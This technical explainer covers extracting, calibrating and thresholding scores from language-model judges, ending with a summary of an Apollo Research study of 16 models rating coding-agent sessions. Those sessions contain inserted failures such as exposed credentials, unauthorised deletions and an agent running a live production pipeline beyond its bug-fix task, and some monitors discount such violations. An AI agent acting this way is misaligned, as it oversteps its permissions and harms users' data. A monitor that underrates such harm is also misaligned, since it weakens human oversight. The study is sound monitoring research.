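The basic calculation works only if each rating is a single token. For GPT-4o-mini, a number such as 85 is one token, but other models write it as "8" followed by "5". A program that reads only the first token will then record 85 as 8.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to rate the coherence of answers from 0 to 100 and discarded those below 50. Nadaf checked the judge's output and saw that its first token was almost always a single digit. Averaging over that token would have given every answer a score below 10, and the program would have discarded all of them without reporting an error. Nadaf found this problem before it affected the results.

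The mistake would have been easy to notice here because it would have left no answers, but in other settings it could produce plausible results. On a 0–100 scale, 85 would become 8 and rank below 9, and 100 would become 1. Even on the common 1–10 scale, a 10 starts with the same digit as a 1, so a judge that is certain a message deserves the highest harm rating would appear to give it the lowest.

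The correct method multiplies the probabilities along the sequence of tokens:

$$P(85) = P(\text{"8"}) \times P(\text{"5"} \mid \text{"8"})$$

If the score 85 is split into the tokens "8" and "5", its probability is the probability of "8" multiplied by the probability of "5" once the judge has written "8". Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, used this calculation when language models chose numbers from 0 to 30 in economic games. They counted a digit as a complete answer only if the next token ended the answer. Without this check, the probability of 2 would include the probability of 20 and 23. On a 0–100 scale, the same check is needed to distinguish 10 from 100.

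Suppose a judge starts its rating with "8" with probability 0.7 and with "9" with probability 0.3:

| First token | Next token | Rating | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8" (0.7) | "5" (0.6) | 85 | 0.42 |
| "8" (0.7) | "0" (0.3) | 80 | 0.21 |
| "8" (0.7) | end of answer (0.1) | 8 | 0.07 |
| "9" (0.3) | "0" (0.5) | 90 | 0.15 |
| "9" (0.3) | "5" (0.5) | 95 | 0.15 |

The expected score is 80.8. Reading only the first token would give 8.3.

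A single reply is not enough to fill in this table. If the judge writes "85", the interface returns the probabilities for the next token after "8", but not after "9". The developer has to run the judge again with "9" already written, which is easy with a local model but impossible with some commercial interfaces. Without that second run, 30% of the probability remains unassigned.

Nadaf avoided the calculation by using constrained decoding to get a complete written number, but the resulting scale was coarse. Across 2,100 answers, the judge's alignment ratings, which measured how well-behaved an answer was, took only ten different values, all multiples of five. More than four fifths were either 20 or 30. Because Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30, the measured rate of misalignment depended mostly on which of these two numbers the judge wrote. Nadaf relied mainly on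 other measures for this reason.

For a new system, the easiest solution is to use one-digit ratings, such as 1–9 or 0–5. The developer should still check a few outputs for the space and spelling variants described above. TrustJudge's tests include Qwen2.5 judges, so anyone using its 100-point scale with Qwen2.5 models needs to check how the model splits numbers into tokens.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

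Commercial interfaces often return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) rates coherence from 0 to 100 with GPT-4o-mini and averages the numbers that appear among the top 20 tokens, the most that OpenAI's interface provided. At least 81 of the 101 possible ratings are therefore missing from each calculation.

How much this matters depends on the probability that the missing ratings have. If the visible ratings have a total probability $c$, and the scale runs from $l$ to $u$, the error in the expected score is at most

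$$(1-c)(u-l)$$

On a 0–100 scale, the missing ratings could shift the score by at most 2 points when $c = 0.98$ and at most 10 points when $c = 0.90$. The error is usually smaller, because a shift this large would require all the visible ratings to be at one end of the scale and all the missing ones at the other. Montero-Porras and colleagues could see only the top five tokens. They excluded a case from analyses that need the whole distribution if the valid answers among those five had a total probability below 0.90.

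The limit on returned tokens hardly matters on short scales. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* uses a 1–5 scale with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also returns probabilities for only 20 tokens, and gives any missing rating a probability of 0.00001. This changes the expected score by at most about 0.00004 per missing rating. Gulati and Wunder recalculated their YES scores using only the top 20 tokens, and AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. In any test, at most 7 of 4,883 solutions had neither YES nor NO among the top 20.

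Some interfaces return no probabilities at all. The developer can then ask for the rating several times at temperature 1 and average the results. With direct scoring, this average approaches the expected score as the number of runs $n$ grows, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. For item A, $\sigma$ is 0.81, so the standard error is 0.26 after 10 runs and 0.08 after 100. Ten runs would usually be enough to tell item A from item B, whose expected scores differ by a full point. Getting the standard error down to 0.05 would take 264 runs. At a lower temperature the ratings vary less, but their average approaches a different number.

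Repeated sampling often misses unlikely ratings, which token probabilities show in a single run. If the judge has a 2% chance of rating a message 10, ten runs will miss that rating 82% of the time, and a hundred runs will miss it 13% of the time.

Sampling can also take more compute than the improvement justifies. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b reason and then predict whether hospital patients would die. They compared a risk probability that the model wrote once with the share of "yes" answers over many runs. The share of "yes" answers ranked patients better only with about 30 or more runs, so the researchers used the written probability in their later tests of untrained models.

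### Stated and token-read risk probabilities

Jang and colleagues compared two ways of getting a risk probability from a single run with reasoning turned off, using the records of 3,228 intensive-care patients. The judge either wrote the probability as a number or answered a question about the outcome. In the second case, they calculated the risk from the probabilities of the two possible answers.

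| Judge and method | Different values | Share with the commonest value | Share with the three commonest | Share with the seven commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, stated | 55 | 37.0% | 55.0% | 75.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, token-read | 1,375 | 2.3% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, stated | 37 | 32.9% | 59.3% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, token-read | 137 | 2.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% |

About 1,190 patients received the same stated probability from gpt-oss-120b, so a hospital could not use that score to choose which of them to check first. When the score was read from token probabilities instead, the largest group with the same score had only about 75 patients.

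Scores read from token probabilities can also repeat, because computers store probabilities with limited precision. Qwen3-14B produced only 137 different scores for 3,228 patients. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, the largest groups of identical scores had between 17 and 173 solutions. These ties had little effect on which solutions a reviewer would check when reviewing the 5% most likely to be wrong, because at most two solutions shared the score at the cut-off.

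Having more values does not prove that the scores are better, since random numbers would have even more. Jang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues that tested six open-weight models on five medical datasets. Probabilities that the models stated in their answers ranked patients less well than those read from token probabilities, and the gap was larger for smaller models and for datasets in which one outcome was rare. Many risk scores are used to find rare cases, so this is a reason to try token probabilities first when the interface provides them.

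Probabilities read from tokens are also easier to improve by training. Each patient record includes the outcome, and ordinary fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the token for that outcome. The records provide no target for a stated number, because they show only whether a patient died, not whether the risk was 10% or 30%. Training a model to write the outcome as a number would teach it to answer only 0% or 100%. Reinforcement learning can reward well-chosen stated probabilities, but the model learns only from the numbers it writes, and at first these cluster on a few values.

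## From raw scores to probabilities and alarm thresholds

Among messages that a judge rates 7 out of 10, the share that are harmful could be 5% or 95%, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of harm. An operator can estimate this share by having people label a sample of messages as harmful or harmless. The invented sample below has 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages, and the judge gave them only five different ratings.

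| Rating | Harmless | Harmful | Observed rate | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 9 | 26 | 24 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 20% | 37% | 26% |
| 7 | 42 | 18 | 30% | 27% | 26% |
| 2 | 896 | 34 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3.7% |

The simplest way to turn ratings into probabilities is to use the observed rate of harmful messages at each rating. Of the 60 messages rated 7, 18 were harmful, so a 7 becomes a probability of 30%. But this method gives an 8 a lower probability than a 7, and with so few messages the difference could easily be due to chance.

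Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the whole sample. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{As + B}}$$

where $s$ is the score. The program picks the $A$ and $B$ that make the labels in the sample most likely, here −0.462 and 4.23. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve can't follow every rate, so a 10 becomes 60% although 80% of the tens were harmful. There were only 20 of them, and a true rate of 60% is quite possible.

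Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the rating rises. It starts from the observed rates and merges neighbouring ratings whose rates are in the wrong order. The 7s and 8s together contain 26 harmful messages out of 100, so both ratings are assigned a probability of 26%.

More flexible maps need more labels. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, recalibrated the confidence scores of Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options. Temperature scaling, described below, was close to its lowest error with 10 labelled items per group of similar questions. Platt scaling needed about 20 items per group to do comparably well, observed rates about 40, and isotonic regression about 80. These numbers are only a rough guide because the items were synthetic and labelled by a language model. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026),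 which combined the verdicts of several judges, found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took few distinct values, as ratings usually do.

Raw scores can also be mapped onto expert ratings instead of probabilities, which suits severity ratings. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to map the ratings of three language models onto those of a medical expert panel. The models had been stricter than the experts, so the mapping raised their scores. Because the maximum was still 5, the raised scores covered a narrower range.

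### What a map cannot change

A strictly increasing map gives a higher output whenever the score is higher, so it does not change the ranking. In the example, AUROC is 0.789 both before and after Platt scaling. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that any threshold on the new scale selects exactly the same items as some threshold on the old scale. Calibrating with such a map therefore gives the operator no new trade-offs between missed harm and false alarms.

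Isotonic regression can remove some of a model's existing confidence levels. When Shen tested 11 small models on two sets of questions, it reduced the average number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3. Platt scaling kept them all.

A mapping that uses only the score cannot separate two items with the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs it could have been asked to choose between. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information, but that takes another query.

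A single calibration map can also hide opposite errors in different groups of questions. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled when pooled, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073, compared with an average of 0.143 across groups. Fitting one correction to all the questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173.

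Khan and Misri then let Laya answer only when its confidence passed a cut-off meant to keep errors near 10%. With the original scores and one cut-off for all groups, it answered 6.9% of questions. Recalibrating each group separately raised this to 46.3%, but keeping the original scores and giving each group its own cut-off raised it almost as much, to 45.4%. An operator who needs an alarm but not a probability may get most of the benefit from separate cut-offs.

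### Language models as risk scorers

Most calibration tests use questions with one right answer, so an ideal model could be certain every time. A model predicting whether a patient will die or a borrower will repay can't always be certain, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduces a test for this kind of prediction, built from US census survey data. Its five tasks concern income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and travel time to work. The main task gives ten facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and asks whether their income is above $50,000.

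They tested 17 models. Sixteen were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Mistral 7B, Mixtral (8x7B and 8x22B), Yi 34B and Gemma (2B and 7B), and the other was GPT-4o mini. Instruction tuning trains a base model to follow requests.

Each model gave two scores. For the token-read score, the program asked a multiple-choice question and averaged the model's probability for the answer "above $50,000" over both orders of the options. For the stated score, the program asked for a probability between 0 and 1, started the answer with "0." and took the model's most likely continuation. The table shows some of the results for 160,000 people on the income task.

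| Model | Token-read ECE | Token-read AUROC | Stated ECE | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

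The language models ranked people well but gave poor probabilities. Most had a higher AUROC than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million people, which scored 0.79, but the regression's ECE was only 0.03. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, did better than every language model on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.90 and an ECE of 0.00.

Instruction tuning made the scores read from token probabilities less calibrated in six of the eight model pairs. Base models gave nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The tuned models' scores stayed polarised even when the facts gave little basis for a prediction. Cruz and colleagues started with only a person's birthplace and race, then added two facts at a time. Across these steps, the standard deviation of Mixtral 8x7B's scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version and from 0.16 to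 0.41 for the tuned one.

Stated scores were better calibrated than token-read scores for eight of the nine tuned models on the income task. The stated scores usually had a slightly lower AUROC, which Cruz and colleagues attribute to ties. They also conclude that instruction tuning improves the calibration of stated scores, but their tables support this only weakly. ECE fell in 25 of the 40 comparisons across the five tasks, and in only four of the eight on income.

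A model can also have a low ECE when its scores don't distinguish between people who will have the outcome and those who won't. On the task about moving house, the tuned Gemma 2B had a stated ECE of 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than giving everyone the same probability.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later work only partly replicates the results. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) used the same software on 31 datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. GPT-4o mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24, while Llama-3.1-8B had a median AUROC of 0.71 and a median ECE of 0.17. Calibration was again poor, but on many tasks the scores were too high for everyone or too low for everyone, instead of too extreme at both ends.

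The closest evidence for moderation comes from *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine guard models (language models trained to label text safe or unsafe) on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. Several guard models assigned most of their labels with over 90% confidence.

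Newer models can do much better on at least one task. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI agents succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But the models were first given the success rates of all the other agents, which is far more help than a judge has when scoring a single message.

### Temperature scaling and written probabilities

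Temperature scaling is a simpler correction than Platt scaling. It uses the softmax formula with temperature from the first section, with $T$ chosen on labelled data. An overconfident model needs a $T$ above 1. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a single temperature reduced ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% for a guard model that gave its label directly.

A probability that the model wrote as text has no logits. If a developer puts the written numbers into the formula, softmax treats them as logits and flattens them. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that with two classes and $T = 1$, written probabilities of 100% and 0% become 73% and 27%. The fitted temperature then has to correct for this flattening. On a set of film reviews, the model's written probabilities were overconfident, yet the best temperature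 was 0.31, which normally indicates underconfidence.

Their repair is to invert softmax first. The logarithm of each written probability serves as its logit:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{e^{\log(p_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\log(p_j)/T}}$$

With $T = 1.39$, the value fitted for Mixtral on film reviews, a written 99% becomes 96%. Wang and colleagues tested Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral on classifying reviews, emotions and requests to a voice assistant. At a sampling temperature of zero, ECE fell in all nine combinations of model and task, for example from 5.2% to 1.0% for Claude 3 on reviews and from 16.9% to 4.9% for Mixtral on emotions. Because zero has no finite logarithm, a program also has to replace written values of 0% and 100% with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%.

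Even the repaired method can't move a probability across 50% when there are two classes. Shen found that this limit matters for small models that state high confidence regardless of their accuracy. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of science questions correctly, and the best temperature reduced its ECE only from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. The constant $B$ in Platt's formula can shift all the scores up or down together, which is also the correction needed for the uniformly high or low scores that Ren and colleagues found.

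### Ties at the alarm threshold

Suppose the operator in the opening example wants a false positive rate of 1%. Of the 1,000 harmless messages, 4 have a rating of 10 and 26 have a rating of 9. An alarm threshold of 10 gives a false positive rate of 0.4% and catches 16% of harmful messages. Lowering the threshold to 9 raises these to 3.0% and 40%. No threshold gives a false positive rate between these two, and recalibrating the ratings doesn't help, because all the 9s get the same probability.

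The operator can reach 1% only by treating some 9s differently from others. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026), a statistical study of clinical test scores, describes the standard solution of flagging tied items at random with a fixed probability. The target allows 10 false alarms and the 10s use up 4 of them, so each 9 should raise an alarm with probability 6/26, or about 23%. The expected recall is then 21.5%. Two identical messages might get different treatment, which could be hard to justify to users. Many operators would therefore do better to accept the threshold with a 0.4% false-alarm rate or get a finer score.

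Ties can also distort an evaluation. Gulati and Wunder warn that when a cut-off falls inside a group of tied scores, the result depends on how the program happens to order them. Recall at 1% false positives is 40% if the harmful 9s come first in the file and 16% if the harmless ones do. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) avoids this by calculating the expected result over all possible orders, which again gives 21.5% here.

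Software that interpolates between thresholds can report rates that no threshold produces. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculated the published results of 21 text classifiers by counting their actual decisions. For one classifier, the reported false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 50%, but only 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%, raised an alarm.

### When harmful messages are rarer than in the sample

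Labelled samples often contain far more harmful messages than live traffic, because a random sample would include too few to study. The probabilities in the opening table are therefore too high for live use. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to convert them. The result is simplest in odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

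$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability from the sample, $\pi$ is the share of harmful messages in the sample, and $p'$ and $\pi'$ are the corresponding values for live traffic. The sample has one harmful message for every 10 harmless ones. If live traffic has one for every 1,000, the odds for every rating shrink by a factor of 100. For a rating of 10, the odds fall from 4 (16 to 4) to 0.04, and the probability falls from 80% to 3.8%. For a rating of 9, the probability falls from 48% to 0.9%.

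These small probabilities can still justify an alarm. If missing a harmful message is 50 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, and correct decisions carry no loss, the operator minimizes expected loss by reviewing every message with a probability of harm above 1/51, or about 2%. At that threshold, the operator reviews messages scored 10 but not those scored 9.

The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful messages has changed, so both harmful and harmless messages in live traffic must resemble their counterparts in the sample. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that this often holds in medicine, where a disease produces similar symptoms whether it is common or rare. The assumption fails if attackers adopt a new technique, or if people labelled only the messages that the judge had already rated highly.

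### How many harmless messages to test

A false positive rate measured on a small sample may be far from the true rate. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless messages is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 patients to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. With no false alarms in 300 harmless messages, the upper bound is about 1%; with none in 50, it is about 6%.

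To support a 1% claim, an operator needs 299 harmless messages with no false alarms, 473 with one or 628 with two. An observed rate of exactly 1% does not support the claim, because 10 false alarms in 1,000 messages give an upper bound of 1.7%. The threshold of 10 in the example passes, because its 4 false alarms in 1,000 messages give an upper bound of 0.91%.

The claim passes only if the operator chose the threshold in advance. If the operator chose among several thresholds, Shen's method for error rates divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With five ratings to choose from, the bound becomes about 1.2%, and the claim fails. Testing the chosen threshold on fresh messages makes this correction unnecessary. Such guarantees need a lot of data. With 200 calibration questions per task, Shen could certify an error rate of at most 20% for only three of 22 combinations of model and task,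 and at most 10% for none.

The bound also applies only to traffic like the sample. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may have a very different false positive rate on real users' messages. The 300 messages should therefore come from the service's own traffic, and the operator needs a new sample when that traffic changes.

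## How stable ratings are across runs and models

A calibration map or threshold works only while the judge keeps rating messages as it did in the labelled sample. Ratings can change when the same judge runs again, and they usually change when another model replaces it. Splitting a judge's error into three parts helps show which remedy will work. The first is noise, which varies from run to run. The second is bias, a constant tendency to rate too high or too low. The third is item-specific error, which is whatever remains, such as always overrating leaked passwords and underrating threats.

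For the rating that judge $j$ gives item $i$ in run $r$,

$$s_{ijr} = t_i + b_j + d_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

where $t_i$ is the correct rating, $b_j$ the leaning, $d_{ij}$ the item-specific error and $e_{ijr}$ the noise. If a program averages $n$ runs of one judge, the mean squared error is

$$b_j^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

so only the noise shrinks. Suppose the program instead averages one run from each of $k$ judges. If their errors are unrelated and their leanings centre on zero, the expected squared error is

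$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}{k}$$

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured all three parts. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Portuguese school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table applies the formulas to the measured variances, and its last column is the square root of the total.

| Score used | Leaning | Item-specific | Noise | Total | Typical error |
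|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 4,048 | 3,716 | 1,877 | 9,641 | 98 points |
| One judge, mean of three runs | 4,048 | 3,716 | 626 | 8,390 | 92 points |
| Three judges, one run each | 1,349 | 1,239 | 626 | 3,214 | 57 points |

Three calls to different judges reduce the error far more than three calls to the same judge. However, the error here is the distance from the average of a very large panel of similar judges, not from human scores. Eleven of the twelve models were harsher than the human reference, and the models' overall mean was 88 points below it. Adding more judges of this kind would not remove their shared bias towards harsher scores.

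Correlation with human scores does not measure leaning, a judge's tendency to score above or below the human reference on average. Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the reference on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, yet all twelve judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. For Sonnet 4.6, leaning made up about 60% of the squared error that remained after averaging three runs.

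### Noise between runs

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models judge each item three times at a temperature of 0.6. All three models were more than a year and a half old by late 2026. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the runs on two of the benchmarks.

| Judge | Released | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | July 2024 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
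| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | January 2025 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Both columns cover choices between categories, not numeric ratings. On SummaC, the judge labels a summary as factually consistent with its source or not, and on MT-Bench it picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie. Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The third benchmark, SummEval, used ratings from 1 to 5. DeepSeek's and Qwen3's ratings of coherence and factual consistency were quite consistent across runs, but all three judges had low alphas on fluency.

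Alpha can be low because the items are similar, even when a judge is consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, fifty times per question and in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict on that question. But the answers were deliberately close in quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so small fluctuations could reverse a verdict. Verdicts on messages that range from harmless to dangerous would probably be more stable.

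In Sunkavalli's tests, setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. No judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so any tendency to score high or low barely changed.

Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that switching off sampling makes judges less accurate, but their SummaC results support this only weakly. Balanced accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average single run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. A majority vote over three runs raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found a similar benefit from averaging ratings on a 1-to-5 scale. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.635 at temperature zero and 0.666 for the mean of five sampled ratings. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.593 and 0.641.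 Part of the gain probably arises because a mean can take finer values than a single rating, as with expected scores.

### Repeatable ratings that people disagree with

A model can give an answer almost the same score every time and still be a poor judge of it. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models from 2024 that run on local hardware, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They rated 300 answers to questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. The prompt used a 0–100 scale and described five bands, from 0–20 to 81–100. Each model rated every answer three times, and nine people independently rated the same answers.

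| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average excess over people's ratings | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. A low temperature alone could make a judge this repeatable, but Tiwari does not report the temperature. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the errors, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. That is unusually high for ratings of text, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly wrong.

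Item-specific errors also differed by subject. On mathematics, LLaMA's correlation with human ratings was 0.026 and Qwen's was 0.506, but LLaMA did better than Qwen on following instructions.

Averaging these two judges would hardly help. Their scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with people. If both judges' scores are first put on a common spread, the correlation of their average with the human ratings is

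$$\frac{0.275 + 0.340}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.531}} \approx 0.35$$

compared with 0.34 for Qwen alone. A plain average of the raw scores would also be about 16 points too high, which is worse than Qwen's 9.5.

### Written anchors for the points on a scale

Written anchors describe what a score means, for example "7: harm that could kill one person". They give different judges the same standard, so in principle they can reduce each judge's overall tendency to score high or low and its errors on particular items, as well as noise.

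Yamauchi and colleagues removed the scoring criteria, including the description of each score, from the prompt. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591, and Llama's fell from 0.641 to 0.555. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, stayed at about 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for Llama. But when GPT-4o gave its score without writing feedback first, removing the criteria lowered alpha from 0.912 to 0.818. Describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, so a developer with little time could start with those two.

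The evidence closest to moderation comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). Ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, rated the toxicity of 521 sentences, and 15 people rated each sentence for comparison. With a minimal prompt, a model's average rating typically differed from people's by 0.21 points on a 1–7 scale. A long prompt with anchors, principles and examples reduced this to 0.12. The effect of the anchors alone is unknown because the long prompt added all three at once.

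Leaning was therefore small in this test, far smaller than in the essay scoring. Errors on single sentences were larger, and 83% of the toxicity judges had a mean absolute error above 0.5 points. A model wrote the short test sentences to cover different levels of toxicity, so they may be easier to rate than real messages in context.

Judges can agree closely if the prompt contains the right answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 marked answers to 24 Taiwanese exam questions. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variance in scores. On twelve of the questions, removing the criteria and score levels but keeping any official answer barely changed the intraclass correlation between judges (0.880 before, 0.888 after). Removing the official answer as well reduced it to 0.628.

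Yamauchi and colleagues found the opposite, that removing the criteria did more damage than removing the reference answer. Their tasks were more open-ended than exam answers, which are easier to check against a key. Severity ratings usually have no key, so they probably can't match Lin's near-perfect agreement. The closest substitute for a key might be a past decision by human reviewers on a very similar message.

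### Sixteen models rating coding agents

For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had 16 models rate 2,904 trajectories for severity. A trajectory is a record of everything a coding agent did in a session. The scale ran from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm), and a rubric explained the levels for each kind of failure. Another model had inserted failures into real sessions: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions and other security problems. The rating models were told which kind of failure to look for, but not what had been inserted or where.

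Models also produced the reference ratings. A separate pipeline of several models, which had information about the inserted failure, scored each trajectory and then reviewed and corrected the score. Apollo adjusted this pipeline until it matched its staff's view in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. A judge therefore does well in this test by agreeing with other language models. If the judge and the reference models all underrate some kind of harm, the test won't reveal it. Averages of several judges may also look better than they are, because the reference combines several models.

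Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest Spearman correlation with the reference, at 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.90 points. These results are with the models' thinking switched on, which mattered mainly for smaller models. The leanings differed by family:

- Claude models tended to give low ratings. They often noticed a violation but discounted it because the work looked local or internal, or because the agent had only planned the action.
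- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations least, though their average ratings were still at or below the reference. GPT-5.4 Nano invented worst-case consequences for routine actions.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash often rated violations as production incidents whatever the context. Gemini 3.5 Flash underrated moderate and severe failures, often because it judged whether the agent had finished its task.

A model can also overrate mild failures and underrate severe ones, so one number doesn't fully describe the bias in its ratings. Two of Apollo's examples show how this affects a threshold. In the milder one, an agent saved a website token to a shared configuration file after correctly noting that such tokens are public by design. In the more severe one, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse.

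| Judge | Public token | Production run |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 8 | not reported |

Ratings of the token ranged from 1 to 8, although the models broadly agreed on the facts. GPT-5.4 Nano treated the token as a credential leak with maximum exposure, while the two Gemini models accepted the agent's reasoning that the token wasn't a secret.

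Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct these ratings. GPT-5.5 gave both items a 7, which was 5 points too high for the token and 1 point too low for the production run. On these two items, that is a leaning of +2 and item-specific errors of +3 and −3. Sonnet 4.6 gave both items a 2. Since each judge rated the two items the same, no threshold on either judge's ratings could flag the production run without also flagging the token. Averaging the ratings from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 puts the items in the right order, with 3.7 for the token and 6.0 for the production run, but a threshold of 7 would still miss the production run.

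### Another run or another model

Across the whole dataset, Apollo found that adding a second run of the same model barely reduced the mean absolute error. The largest models gained least because their ratings varied little between runs. Using a different model for the second run was better in almost all cases, and the average rating from two cheap models was often more accurate than a single rating from an expensive one.

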